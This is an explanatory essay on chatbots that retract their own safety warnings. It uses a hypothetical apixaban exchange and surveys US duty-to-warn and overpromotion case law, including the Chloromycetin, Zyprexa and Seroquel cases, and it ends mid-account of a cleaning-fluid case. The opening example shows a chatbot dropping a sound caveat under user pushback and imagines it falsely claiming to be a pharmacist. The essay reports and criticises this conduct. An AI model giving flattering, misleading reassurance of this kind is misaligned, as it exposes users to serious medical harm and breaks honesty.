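# When a chatbot's conversation undercuts its own safety warnings

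## What does it mean for a chatbot to undercut its own warnings?

A chatbot undercuts its own warning when its reply weakens, removes or denies a warning the user has already received. That warning may come from the company, in its terms of service or on the screen, or from the model, in an answer. Product liability lawyers have long dealt with a related problem, sellers who warn of a danger and then play it down. Researchers who study language models use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give way to the user.

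Suppose a user takes the blood thinner apixaban (Eliquis) for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. The user bruises easily and asks a chatbot whether they can stop the tablets for a while. The chatbot answers that stopping raises the risk of a stroke and that the user should ask the prescribing doctor first. The user replies, "I've skipped doses before and was fine." The chatbot says that in that case the user will probably be fine this time too.

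The chatbot's opening advice was sound. The drug's official US label, the Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis (April 2025 version), has a boxed warning about the danger of stopping early near the top of its first page. The leaflet for patients includes the instruction not to stop without talking to the prescriber. The chatbot dropped this advice one message later, although nothing in the user's reply had made it less sound.

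### Where the warnings sit

The user had probably accepted some warnings before the conversation began. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT for individuals, users agree not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice" and to evaluate it for accuracy before they use it. They also accept, in a clause printed in capital letters, that any use of it is at their sole risk. Companies write such clauses largely to protect themselves. A related OpenAI rule bars people from using the service for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said the rule was meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. OpenAI said that it had not changed how the model behaves. A company can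 therefore rewrite its warnings without changing the chatbot's replies.

Shorter warnings, such as "AI can make mistakes", appear on the screen, often beside the box where the user types. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, call these in-product disclosures. Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, uses a stronger one, "Treat everything it says as fiction", according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The platform adds a notice that the AI is not a licensed professional when a character plays a doctor or therapist, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Other warnings are on help pages, such as Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, which advises users to "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes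 advice" from the company's model.

All of these are standing notices, meaning fixed warnings outside the conversation. A caveat is a warning that the model gives inside an answer, such as the advice to ask the doctor about apixaban. A standing notice has the same wording whether the user asks about a soup recipe or a blood thinner, and arguing with the chatbot doesn't change it. The caveat is more useful because it names the drug, the danger and the person to call, and it appears while the user is deciding. It is also far less stable, because the same system writes the next reply and can weaken the warning there.

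A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" does little to make up for a caveat the assistant has dropped. The notice was on the screen both when the assistant told the user to ask the doctor and when it later told the user not to worry, so it applies equally to both replies. A user who would rather stop the tablets could take it as a reason to discount the warning and believe the reassurance.

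### How a reply undoes a warning

The assistant could have taken back its advice to check with a doctor in several ways. It could have softened the advice by saying that checking is usually best but a few days off the tablets should not matter much. It could have dropped the advice by drawing up a schedule for coming off the tablets without mentioning the doctor again. Or it could have openly contradicted the advice by saying there was no need to bother the doctor. In the example, it told the user they would probably be fine, which both plays down the danger and leaves out the doctor. Real replies often mix the types in this way.

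A false assurance goes further by giving the user a new reason for confidence. Suppose the assistant had written that it was a registered pharmacist and had seen many patients take a break safely. The user would seem to have the professional opinion that the caveat called for, and the standing notice that the AI is no substitute for a professional would appear not to apply. A claim to be human undercuts a notice like Character.AI's in the same way. The risk is greatest where the product is designed to imitate a person. Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Risk Assessment* of Character.AI says that social companions use personal pronouns, describe feelings and express opinions.

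A warning counts as dropped only when a later reply deals with the same danger as though nobody had raised it. If the user moves on to ask about dinner, the assistant doesn't need to repeat its advice to see a doctor, and the warning still stands.

### Retraction and justified update

Pushback is a user's objection to a caveat or a notice, with or without new evidence. Some pushback should succeed. Suppose the user had written instead, "My surgeon told me to stop it two days before my operation." That fits apixaban's label, under which patients should stop the drug at least 48 hours before elective surgery with a moderate or high risk of serious bleeding, and at least 24 hours before surgery with a low risk. An assistant that kept repeating "do not stop without asking a doctor" would ignore that a doctor had already decided, and might frighten the user into taking a tablet before the operation.

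The better reply changes the caveat and keeps the part that still applies. The assistant can tell the user to follow the surgeon's timing, make sure the prescribing doctor knows, and ask when to start again, because the label calls for a restart as soon as the bleeding is under control. This is a justified update, which is a change to a caveat that new, relevant information supports. A retraction is a later reply that drops, minimizes or contradicts an earlier caveat or standing notice without good reason. An update can also strengthen a warning, as it should if the user mentions a past stroke.

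The test is how much new information bears on the danger, not whether it is new, since "I've skipped doses before and was fine" is new information too. Here, figures on the label allow a rough calculation. At the end of a large trial that compared apixaban with warfarin, an older blood thinner, most of the apixaban patients switched to a drug of warfarin's type, and some may have lacked full protection during the change. Over the next 30 days, 21 of the 6,791 apixaban patients (0.3%) had a stroke or a clot that blocked an artery elsewhere, compared with 5 of the 6,569 patients (0.1%) who had taken warfarin throughout and mostly stayed on it. The numbers of events are small, and the comparison wasn't designed to measure the effect of stopping. Taken at face value, the rate was about four times as high after the switch, yet about 997 in every 1,000 patients still had neither a stroke nor such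 a clot.

We would therefore expect one person to come through unharmed whether or not a gap is dangerous. Someone who saw a 50% chance that gaps raise the risk this much should lower it only to about 49.9% after learning that one person got through such a month unharmed. The user's experience is even weaker evidence, because skipping a dose is different from stopping the drug. The tablets are taken twice a day and, according to FDA labeling, the drug's effect lasts 24 hours or more after the last dose, so much of the protection may remain after one missed tablet, while none remains after a few weeks without the drug.

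The figures also show why a retraction can be hard to spot. "You will probably be fine" is true in that most people who stop taking the drug for a month will not have a stroke. But the caveat was about an unlikely event that can kill or disable, not the most likely outcome. Someone who checked the assistant's replies one at a time for accuracy might find nothing wrong with either.

The line is less clear when the assistant cannot check a user's claim that would matter a great deal if true. The user may have misheard the surgeon or may not have one. An assistant can handle much of this uncertainty by saying that its advice applies if the surgeon gave that instruction and knew about the apixaban. Repetition, irritation and "I know my own body" do not call for a similar adjustment, since a user could write any of them just as easily if the danger were real.

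The assistant can stand by its warning without being cold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says a good response in a sensitive conversation acknowledges the user's beliefs without reinforcing them. In the blood thinner exchange, the assistant could write that it is good the earlier gaps did no harm, explain why they are weak evidence that a longer one is safe, and suggest calling the doctor about the bruising, which was the user's real complaint.

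The tendency to give way instead is an example of sycophancy, which Anthropic defines roughly as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and good for them. It is partly a result of preference training. Developers have a model write two or more answers to the same prompt, and human or automated raters choose the one they prefer. The developers then adjust the model to make it more likely to give the kind of answer raters prefer, often using a second model that predicts the raters' choices. If raters tend to favor agreeable answers, the model can learn to agree with users.

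### The legal terms

American product liability law starts from a duty to warn, which requires suppliers to take reasonable care to tell users of dangers they would not otherwise recognize. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, describes it in *The Institute in the Courts* (2022) as a duty to adequately warn the ultimate user of latent dangers. Lawyers still argue over whether a chatbot counts as a product.

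A person who sues over a missing warning can usually claim negligence or strict liability. A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonably careful manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it. Strict liability puts less weight on the manufacturer's conduct. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff can meet the knowledge requirement by showing that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the defendant made or sold the product. The duty to warn can also continue after the sale. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* has optional wording for drugs that includes a continuing duty to warn doctors for as long as the product is in use.

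An adequate warning meets the duty in content, prominence and manner of delivery. The boxed warning for apixaban, for example, names the danger and what brings it on, suggests a precaution, and appears inside a border on the first page. "AI can make mistakes" does none of this for a person with atrial fibrillation. The legal standard is loose. Under the institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, writes that this test has "bedeviled courts and commentators alike" and supports a proposal by the scholars Henderson and Twerski to add a "reasonable alternative warning" requirement. Someone would have to identify the better warning that the seller could have given. In the blood thinner exchange,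 that warning would be easy to identify because the assistant had written it one reply earlier.

More warnings are not always better. A warning costs almost nothing to add, so leaving one out can easily look negligent after an accident, but Open Casebook's *Products Liability* materials point out that too many warnings can desensitize or confuse readers. American courts have also held that a manufacturer's promotion can cancel an otherwise adequate warning.

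Under the learned intermediary rule, a prescription drug maker satisfies its duty to warn patients when it adequately warns the prescribing doctor, as Justice Owens (2022) wrote for the Washington Supreme Court in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) explained that patients generally lack the training to evaluate technical information about a drug and may endanger themselves if they react to it unaided, while a doctor can weigh the risks against the particular patient's needs. The doctor then has the duty to tell the patient what matters. If the doctor fails to pass on an adequate warning, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not against the manufacturer.

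There is no doctor between a chatbot and its user. The caveat "ask your doctor first" is meant to bring one in. When the assistant withdraws it, the user is left to weigh the risk alone, and the learned intermediary rule is based on the assumption that patients cannot do this well.

Even when a warning is plainly inadequate, the plaintiff must also prove causation by showing that the failure to warn was a substantial factor in the harm. Groban explains that this standard includes the "but for" test, under which the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's failure, and that the failure's contribution need only be more than negligible or theoretical.

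Suppose the user stops the apixaban and has a stroke two weeks later. The user would have to show that stopping the drug can cause strokes, that it caused this one, and that they would have acted differently if the warning had stayed in place. The label is strong evidence for the first point. The trial figures support the second, even though a stroke was unlikely when the assistant wrote its reply. If the gap in protection explains the whole difference between 0.3% and 0.1%, then about three in four of the strokes and clots in the group that switched would not have happened without it. The missed tablets would therefore be the most likely cause of the user's stroke.

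The last point may be the hardest to prove. This user had skipped doses before and was already looking for a reason to stop, so the company could argue that the user would have stopped taking the tablets whatever the assistant wrote. In prescription drug cases, California courts ask what an objectively prudent person in the patient's position would have done, rather than simply accepting what the patient believes in hindsight. A prudent person who had just read that stopping could cause a stroke might well have called the doctor if the next message had not made the call seem unnecessary.

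## When does promotion cancel an adequate warning?

Promotion can cancel an adequate warning when it persuades people to disregard the warning and someone is hurt as a result. Lawyers call this overpromotion. American courts developed much of the rule in lawsuits over Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that Parke, Davis began selling in 1949. The company had warned doctors many times about the drug's worst side effect, but the patients and families who sued argued that its sales campaign had undone those warnings. Juries agreed, and appeal courts in California and Pennsylvania upheld verdicts against the company. Later courts have asked for much stronger evidence that the promotion influenced the doctor who wrote the prescription.

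### The warnings and the sales campaign

Chloromycetin (chloramphenicol) works against a wide range of infections, but in some patients it causes aplastic anemia, an often fatal condition in which the bone marrow doesn't make enough blood cells. By 1952 the FDA had received reports of a connection. After investigating with the help of the National Research Council, it decided that the drug should stay available for careful use in serious diseases. It also prescribed a label warning that linked blood disorders to "intermittent or prolonged use" and called blood tests essential. A longer version for the package circular told doctors not to use the drug indiscriminately or for minor infections.

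Parke, Davis complied immediately and did more than the FDA had asked. In *Love v. Wolf*, a 1964 California Court of Appeal decision, Presiding Justice Pierce described letters the company sent to 200,000 physicians in July 1952, which acknowledged that many of the known cases had been fatal. The company sent a second letter in August and ran full-page announcements in the American Medical Association's journal. By one estimate, it had put warnings before the medical profession 85 to 90 million times before the events in that case.

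That is more than 400 warnings for every physician on the mailing list, but doctors probably saw far fewer. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.*, the leading decision of the California Supreme Court, Sullivan (1973) pointed out that many doctors never saw the label or the package insert, because a pharmacist filled the prescription. A busy doctor could easily have overlooked the letters in the daily mail.

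Doctors did meet the company's sales representatives, known as detail men, of whom Parke, Davis had 600 or 700. Several doctors testified in *Love* that these men praised the drug and minimized its dangers. The company's president had told them there was "no valid scientific proof" that Chloromycetin caused aplastic anemia, and the company instructed them to tell doctors this was its position. The detail men also learned that the FDA had cleared the drug with no restrictions on the range of diseases it could treat.

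Pierce accepted that these statements may have been literally true. The FDA had left the choice of patients to doctors, but it had also advised against using the drug for minor infections. A doctor who heard only about the clearance could be misled by a true statement, much as the apixaban user was when told that they would probably be fine. The printed advertisements could mislead in the same way. They carried a short version of the warning, but one also stated that more than 11 million patients had taken the drug and described its side effects as infrequent and generally mild.

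Some of the promotion had no warning. Sullivan listed calendars, rulers and other gifts with the drug's name on them, and full-page "reminder" advertisements in medical journals that left out the side effects. The 1962 edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a drug encyclopedia that doctors used widely, described Chloromycetin without a warning, although earlier editions had included one. The detail men gave no spoken warnings, though the brochures they left apparently contained written ones. Management wrote letters encouraging them to counter the worries of doctors who raised the danger. One physician testified that detail men had told colleagues that the risks were exaggerated, or that the anemia came from impurities the company had since removed.

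### How the rule developed

Carney Love went to Dr. John Wolf in 1958 with a sore gum after a dentist pulled a tooth, and again later that year with bronchitis. Wolf prescribed Chloromycetin both times. With refills, she received 96 capsules, and Wolf ordered no blood tests. The next spring a doctor diagnosed aplastic anemia. A jury awarded her $334,046 against Wolf and Parke, Davis, but the Court of Appeal threw out the verdict because of her lawyer's flagrant misconduct, of which it counted some 60 instances.

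Parke, Davis wanted the court to end the case against it, arguing that it had given the required warnings and that Wolf knew about the danger from those warnings, from medical school and from his own research as an intern. Pierce refused, writing that if the promotion had induced Wolf to disregard the earlier warnings, "the warning given is thereby withdrawn or cancelled".

He also required that the jury be able to find that Wolf had prescribed the drug for a type of infection for which the company's advertising or detail men had recommended it. If the company had promoted Chloromycetin only for typhoid, a doctor who gave it for a sore gum would have been acting on his own judgment.

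Wolf gave unusually direct evidence that the promotion had influenced him. He testified that in 1958 the detail men had begun to bring up the drug again, with brochures suggesting that it was not as bad as it had seemed in 1952. He said he had relied partly on them and partly on the fact that his fellow physicians were using the drug, and had come to think that a serious reaction was no more likely than with other drugs. Other doctors testified that the company's claims had affected their prescribing to some extent, though one said he had taken them with a grain of salt.

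At the second trial, the jury awarded $180,000 against Parke, Davis and cleared Wolf. The company appealed, arguing that the verdicts contradicted each other. In *Love v. Wolf* (1967), Justice Bray held that they did not, because the jury could have believed that Wolf was entitled to rely on what the company told him and would not have used the drug otherwise. Bray upheld the award and wrote that the company's liability rested more on overpromotion than on anything missing from the 1952 label. He also upheld the trial judge's order for a new trial of the claim against Wolf.

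In the Pennsylvania case, Mary Ann Incollingo was four when her pediatrician, Dr. Cucinotta, prescribed Chloromycetin for a throat infection in January 1960, as he had done twice before. When her mother wanted more, she called her own osteopath, Dr. Levin, who authorized refills by telephone without ever having examined Mary Ann. Mary Ann developed aplastic anemia and died in 1962, and a jury awarded $215,000 against the two doctors and Parke, Davis. Affirming the judgment in *Incollingo v. Ewing*, Pomeroy (1971) wrote that it was for the jury to decide whether the detail men's sales effort had "cancelled out" the printed warning.

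The two doctors gave opposite accounts of the promotion. Cucinotta said that he had read the warnings, knew the danger and had not been swayed by anyone. Levin said that the detail men had practically ignored the warning and played it down, and that he had believed the drug was very safe. Pomeroy held that Levin's account could support a verdict against the company. But he did not accept that a qualified doctor "can so easily turn himself into a dupe", and he held that Levin was not excused, because the warnings and the medical literature were there for him to read.

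A company can therefore be liable for making a sales pitch even if the doctor was careless in believing it.

Phyllis Stevens was a 38-year-old mother of three who hoped to work as a substitute teacher. Dr. Beland operated on her lungs in September 1964 and prescribed Chloromycetin six times over the next three months to guard against infection. Her bone marrow failed, and she died of pneumonia on Christmas Day 1965. A jury awarded her family $400,000. The trial judge thought this was far too much and ordered a new trial on damages unless the family accepted about $64,700, but he gave no adequate written reasons. The California Supreme Court unanimously restored the full award.

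Sullivan wrote for the court that an adequate warning to the medical profession may be "eroded or even nullified by overpromotion" if a vigorous sales program persuades the prescribing doctor to disregard it. This is the usual statement of the rule, but Sullivan held that the jury could find both that Parke, Davis had watered down its warnings and that it had overpromoted the drug. The jurors may therefore have thought the printed warning was too weak to begin with. Witnesses in *Love* and *Incollingo* also disputed whether the label was adequate, so none of these verdicts shows that a jury found a warning fully adequate and then held the company liable for its promotion alone. Bray's remark about the second *Love* verdict comes closest to showing this.

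### What the patient has to prove

A patient who relies on overpromotion must show that the maker knew, or had reason to know, of a danger. The maker will usually have given a warning, and the patient must show that the maker's conduct led the prescriber to disregard it and that the patient was harmed as a result.

The danger was the easiest part to prove in the Chloromycetin cases. Medical journals had linked the drug to blood disorders soon after its launch, and the FDA had investigated. Aplastic anemia was rare, but that made no difference. Pierce noted that the duty to warn can apply even if a drug will injure only a small percentage of its users.

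The company could be negligent even if it believed what it was telling doctors. Pierce thought that its officers and researchers sincerely doubted that Chloromycetin caused the disease and considered their promotion justified. Their sincerity might have been a good defense to a fraud claim, but Love was suing for negligence. Her experts testified that doctors should use the drug only for a few serious infections. The company had reason to know of such opinions, some of which had appeared in widely read journals, and reasonable care could require it to take them into account even if it disagreed.

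A drug company can lead doctors to disregard a warning in several ways. A detail man who tells a doctor that the reports of anemia are exaggerated contradicts the warning directly. The line about FDA clearance was subtler, giving doctors a reason to think the warning less important. Gifts and reminder advertisements kept the drug's name in front of doctors without mentioning the danger. Sullivan counted all of these as evidence, but he thought the detail men's silence about the warning was the most important, because they could have passed it on at no extra burden to the company.

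Pomeroy also approved an argument that doesn't depend on what any salesman told a doctor. A jury may find a warning insufficient if the company knows that doctors are widely disregarding it and leaves the wording unchanged. In *Incollingo*, a medical expert for the family estimated that 75% to 80% of Philadelphia's practicing physicians would have prescribed Chloromycetin for the child's condition, which the expert considered relatively trivial. The jury could infer that the warning against use in minor infections was not working, and that the company should have seen this from how doctors were using its product.

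### Why following FDA rules was not enough

Parke, Davis had put the FDA's words on its label. The courts treated this as relevant but not decisive. Sullivan explained that a warning required by an agency may be only a minimum. A manufacturer that knows of greater dangers than the warning describes may have to go further.

The FDA required a warning only in advertising that made specific recommendations about uses and doses. A reminder advertisement, which gave little more than the drug's name, could leave the warning out and still comply. Compliance therefore did not show that the company's promotion as a whole had left doctors properly warned.

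In a North Carolina case, two-year-old Timothy Salmon developed aplastic anemia after his doctor prescribed Chloromycetin in 1968, first for an injury to his palate and then for bronchitis. Parke, Davis had been using a longer warning since 1961, which ruled out the drug for trivial infections, and the trial judge held that this warning was adequate as a matter of law. Butzner (1975), in *Salmon v. Parke, Davis and Company*, reversed that ruling for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He pointed to stronger language that the FDA had proposed and the company had opposed. The FDA wanted the warning to recommend hospital treatment where possible and to tell doctors that they "must" take certain precautions, while the company preferred "should". A jury could find that an adequate warning required the FDA's version.

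### Why the doctor's own knowledge was not enough

Parke, Davis's best argument in *Stevens* was that Beland already knew the danger that a warning is meant to convey. He testified that he was aware of the drug's link to aplastic anemia and of some risk of death from prolonged use. On this view, his decision to prescribe it anyway was a superseding cause, meaning a later act by someone else that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability.

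The first of Sullivan's two answers was about evidence. Beland remembered receiving visits from drug salesmen and reading journals that carried the Chloromycetin advertisements, though he could not recall any specific information that came directly from Parke, Davis. An expert physician testified that the promotion had "played a role" in leading doctors to prescribe the drug when they should not have. From this evidence, the jury could infer that the promotion had also influenced Beland, "consciously or subconsciously", even though his own testimony suggested otherwise.

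The second answer was that the company could be liable even if Beland knew of the danger. A careless company is still liable when someone else's later mistake contributes to the harm, if it could reasonably have foreseen that mistake. The promotion was negligent because it created the risk that doctors would prescribe Chloromycetin too freely despite what they knew. Sullivan went further and called such prescriptions the "desired result" of the campaign.

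This second answer seems right to the extent that knowing about a risk differs from giving it proper weight. Wolf had studied the danger during his training and had not forgotten the warning, but after the visits and brochures of 1958 he came to think that Chloromycetin was no riskier than other drugs. If knowledge were always a complete defense, a company could warn a doctor once and then spend years persuading the same doctor that the warning was overblown.

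The reasoning still applies only if the promotion had some effect. Pierce made clear that if a doctor overprescribes for reasons unrelated to the promotion, the company isn't liable, however negligent its sales campaign was. It is harder to say what counts as proof of an effect that the doctor may not have noticed.

### How little evidence can be enough

*Salmon* probably required the least evidence of overpromotion of any case. Timothy's doctor had received a calendar advertising Chloromycetin, along with a sample of the drug that included a warning. The trial judge thought this could not be overpromotion. Butzner called the evidence "slight" but let it go to a jury. The calendar could stay on the doctor's desk as a constant reminder to prescribe the drug long after the sample and its warning were gone, and she would have no package in front of her when she wrote a prescription.

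The ruling allowed a jury to consider whether the calendar had cancelled the warning, along with several criticisms of the warning itself, but it did not decide the question. The inference that the calendar cancelled the warning is weak, because there was no sign that it contained any reassurance about safety, and the doctor had access to the full warning in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*. If a branded calendar is enough for a trial, almost any drug company that markets its products could face one.

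But two years later, in a case about an oral contraceptive made by Searle, the same court agreed with the trial judge that the evidence of overpromotion was too weak for a jury to consider (Fourth Circuit, 1977).

### Proof about the individual doctor

Since then, several courts have required evidence that connects the promotion to the prescription that harmed the patient. One was the Second Circuit, in *Dean v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2010). Dwight Dean, who had schizophrenia, took the antipsychotic Zyprexa almost continuously for more than four years and developed diabetes. His doctor, Roger Rousseau, testified that he knew about the link between the drug and diabetes when he first prescribed it. Dean answered that overpromotion had cancelled any warning.

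Nobody disputed that Eli Lilly had aimed a vigorous sales campaign at Rousseau. But the judges found no evidence that its salespeople had misled him about diabetes or caused him to prescribe the drug. He said he had based his choice on Dean's earlier success on Zyprexa, the family's wishes and his own assessment of Dean. The court contrasted this with a related case in which Lilly salespeople had flatly denied the link to diabetes. The decision is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, and the judges weren't sure that Florida law recognized the overpromotion argument.

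In *Patteson v. Astrazeneca, LP*, Boasberg (2012) took a similar approach in the District of Columbia. Kay Patteson had developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements, after her doctor prescribed the antipsychotic Seroquel for insomnia, a use the FDA had not approved. The label discussed tardive dyskinesia in its own section, and the doctor, John Maloney, knew of the risk but considered it very low. Patteson could show that AstraZeneca's representatives had visited him 31 times between 2002 and 2007, but not what they had told him.

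Boasberg adopted a test from the Zyprexa litigation that requires a patient to provide "individualized proof" that overpromotion caused the doctor to start or continue the prescription. The number of visits from sales representatives was not enough unless the patient could link them to misinformation that would have made the warning ineffective. Maloney could not recall any specific promotional message and testified that no representative had suggested Seroquel for insomnia. He chose it because it was not addictive and the patient was dependent on alcohol. Boasberg dismissed the claims against AstraZeneca without deciding whether District of Columbia law recognizes overpromotion.

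*Motus v. Pfizer* (2001) is weaker authority on promotion than the decisions it is often grouped with. Victor Motus shot himself six days after Dr. Gerald Trostler prescribed him the antidepressant Zoloft, and his widow argued that Pfizer should have warned of a risk of suicide. In *Order Granting Summary Judgment to Defendant*, Judge Matz ruled for Pfizer because the widow had no evidence that a better warning would have changed what Trostler did. Trostler had not read the package insert until after the death. Matz added that the overpromotion argument would probably fail too, since Trostler denied relying on anything from Pfizer, but the ruling did not depend on that point.

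Trostler had discounted reports about suicide because of his own experience with patients. Under *Stevens*, a court might have let a jury consider whether Pfizer's representatives had helped him discount them. Matz treated Trostler's unequivocal denial as nearly decisive, whereas Sullivan had let the jury reject Beland's testimony and rely on evidence about the profession as a whole.

The Stevens family's better evidence explains part of the difference. They had the company's letters to its sales force, and an expert who could describe what detail men were telling doctors. Many witnesses had also testified that Beland's prescription fell below local medical standards. When a doctor who knows of a danger makes a choice that other doctors call unsound, it is reasonable to ask what led to it. Rousseau and Maloney, by contrast, had given ordinary medical reasons for their choices. The stage of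 the litigation explains little of the difference. The *Stevens* court was reviewing a jury's verdict, while the later judges were deciding whether to hold a trial, but judges have to read the evidence in the patient's favor in both situations.

The rulings still conflict on expert evidence. Patteson offered sworn testimony from a doctor that AstraZeneca had promoted Seroquel as a sleep aid to him and to colleagues. Stephen McConnell, a defense lawyer, writes on the *Drug and Device Law* blog that Boasberg rejected this testimony because the doctor had no personal knowledge of the visits to Maloney. As far as the opinion shows, the expert in *Stevens* had no personal knowledge of visits to Beland either, yet Sullivan accepted similar testimony about what colleagues had heard. Pomeroy had also allowed evidence of promotion to the whole profession, though he called the question close. He thought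 such evidence could help a jury decide whether to believe each doctor's account, including Cucinotta's claim that nothing had influenced him.

Evidence of how promotion affects doctors in general can support a finding about one doctor, but only if the effect is large. Suppose that 20 doctors in every 100 would prescribe a drug for minor infections without any promotion, and that 50 do so after a sales campaign. If the campaign discouraged nobody, 30 of those 50 prescribed the drug because of it. The chance that it made the difference for any one of them is therefore 60%, which is more likely than not, even if all 50 sincerely believe that they decided for themselves. But if 40 in 100 would have prescribed the drug anyway, the chance drops to 20%. The expert in *Stevens* testified that promotion had played a role but did not quantify it.

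Asking doctors what influenced them is an imperfect test, because people are often poor judges of this and a doctor whom the patient is also suing has a personal stake in the answer. Cucinotta had an interest in appearing careful, and Levin had an interest in blaming the salesmen. A judge who treats one denial as conclusive will miss any influence the doctor didn't notice.

### The case against the doctrine

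Lawyers who defend drug companies tend to dislike the idea. McConnell, who disclosed that he had once worked for AstraZeneca on other Seroquel cases, calls overpromotion one of plaintiffs' most overused theories. He compares it to a complaint of seduction because, in his view, patients who cannot point to a lie argue instead that the company made its product too attractive to resist. He asks how a jury could tell that promotion had stopped a doctor from thinking like a doctor. He also thinks the individual proof that Boasberg required will almost never exist.

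This is a fair objection to claims based only on the amount of promotion. The thirty-one visits might have been accurate briefings, and a company is allowed to be enthusiastic about a useful drug. Without evidence of the content, a jury would be guessing. The objection also applies to the calendar in *Salmon*.

This argument is much less convincing against the evidence in *Love* and *Stevens*. The patients there could point to particular statements, such as the claim that no valid proof linked the drug to anemia, and compare them with the warning that doctors were supposed to follow. A jury can see that a salesman who calls a risk exaggerated undermines a label's warning that the risk is serious, even without a theory of how promotion seduces doctors. Juries already have to judge a doctor's state of mind whenever a patient claims that a better warning would have led to a different prescription.

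Companies should also be held to what their salespeople tell doctors for a practical reason, which is that doctors depend on them for information. Harpst (1974), in *A Prescription Warning*, a note in the *Pepperdine Law Review*, argued that doctors got most of their information about drugs from drug makers, and thought they were hardly better placed in that respect than ordinary consumers. The note describes *Sterling Drug v. Yarrow*, a 1969 federal appeals decision about a company that warned doctors through letters, product cards and the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, but never told its salespeople, known as detail men, to mention the danger. The court thought it reasonable to expect the company to warn through all of its usual channels, including the salespeople who were already visiting doctors, though it did not demand the most effective method imaginable, such as a personal messenger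 to every doctor.

McConnell's prediction that individual proof will almost never turn up might mean that promotion seldom changes a doctor's mind, or that the proof is very hard to get even when promotion does. Sales visits leave few records of what anyone told the doctor, and Maloney and Trostler remembered little about theirs. A test that depends on such memories would excuse an effective campaign as readily as a harmless one. It would probably be better to require evidence of what the company communicated and evidence that it reached the doctor, then let a jury infer the effect if the prescription is otherwise hard to explain.

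### The presumption that people heed warnings

In some states, a heeding presumption makes causation easier to prove. Once a patient shows that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that the doctor would have followed an adequate one. The maker then has to produce evidence that a better warning would have made no difference. If it produces none, the presumption satisfies the patient's burden on this point.

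The presumption grew out of a comment in the American Law Institute's second *Restatement* of tort law. The comment was meant to help sellers, and it let a seller who gave a warning assume that people would read and heed it. Courts reasoned that if sellers could rely on this assumption, patients should be able to rely on it when sellers did not warn. Matz cited decisions applying the presumption in Ohio and Massachusetts, and one predicting that Texas would adopt it. Mississippi had not adopted it, and he concluded that California would not apply it to prescription drugs. He relied partly on an earlier California case in which a mother had given her child aspirin without reading the label or having it translated. The court found no causal link between the label and the child's illness, and did not mention the presumption.

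A heeding presumption matters most when the doctor cannot give useful evidence. In *Using the Learned Intermediary Doctrine at Each Stage of the Litigation*, an article for defense lawyers, Rybicki and Sacks (2025) describe a South Carolina case that ended because the prescriber had died before anyone could take testimony and the patient could not find the medical records. With the presumption, this gap in the evidence would have counted against the manufacturer. They therefore warn defense lawyers in states that have the presumption, such as Kansas, that not questioning the doctor may be risky.

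The presumption does not fit overpromotion well. It was designed for cases in which the warning was missing or too weak, to settle what a doctor would have done with a better one. In an overpromotion case, the doctor may have had a good warning and disregarded it. A patient would have to argue that the doctor would have heeded the same warning if the company had not undermined it. That is plausible, but the patient would still have to prove that the promotion undermined the warning, because the presumption does not cover that point.

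The 2025 decisions that Rybicki and Sacks collect concern causation rather than promotion, and they show that the outcome can depend on what the doctor knew or would have done. In February a federal judge in Massachusetts ended a claim over BioZorb, an implanted device, because the patient had no evidence that the surgeon would have avoided it if the manufacturer had warned adequately. In June a judge in Washington State dismissed a complaint against Bayer that did not allege that a proper warning would have changed the doctor's decision. A New York appeals court ruled for the maker of CoolSculpting, a cosmetic treatment, after the prescriber testified that the dangers of putting ice on bare skin were basic medical knowledge. *Stevens* suggests that a patient could answer such a defense by showing that promotion led the prescriber to take a known danger too lightly.

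California has made causation easier for patients to prove. In *Himes* (2024), its Supreme Court held that a patient can prove causation even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment, as long as the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. Rybicki and Sacks object that this is inconsistent with a rule that directs warnings to doctors. *Himes* would have changed the argument in *Motus*, where the widow's lawyer asked Trostler whether he would tell patients about an increased risk of suicide if he knew of one, and he said yes. Matz thought this was the wrong question because it did not establish that Trostler would have withheld the drug. After *Himes* it would be a good question, but the widow would still have had to explain how a warning in the package insert could have reached a doctor who had not read it.

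## Does the rule hold for products sold directly to users?

The rule can apply when no doctor is involved, but courts use it differently. In the drug cases, patients had to show that promotion had changed a doctor's mind. When a company sells to the public, the same person sees the promotion and receives the warning. This makes the promotion's effect easier to prove, but it also lets the company argue that users knew the danger and are themselves to blame. Courts have dealt with both issues in cases about a cleaning fluid, cigarettes and a car.

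### How a name weakened the warning on a can

In May 1942 Helen Maize, a 33-year-old mother of two, cleaned the rugs in two rooms of her home with Atlantic Safety-Kleen, a fluid that was 45% carbon tetrachloride. Her brother had brought her a two-gallon can from the company where he worked. She cleaned for much of the morning and again in the afternoon and evening. She had a headache by noon and was ill by night. The fumes had destroyed her liver and kidneys, and she died 13 days later. By the trial judge's figures, a full can could give off about 30,000 times the amount of vapor that was safe in a room of 1,000 cubic feet.

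The can had a warning at the very bottom of its two narrow sides. Under the word "Caution", in type an eighth of an inch high, the maker told users not to inhale the fumes and to use the fluid only in a well-ventilated place. The name Safety-Kleen stood out on all four sides.

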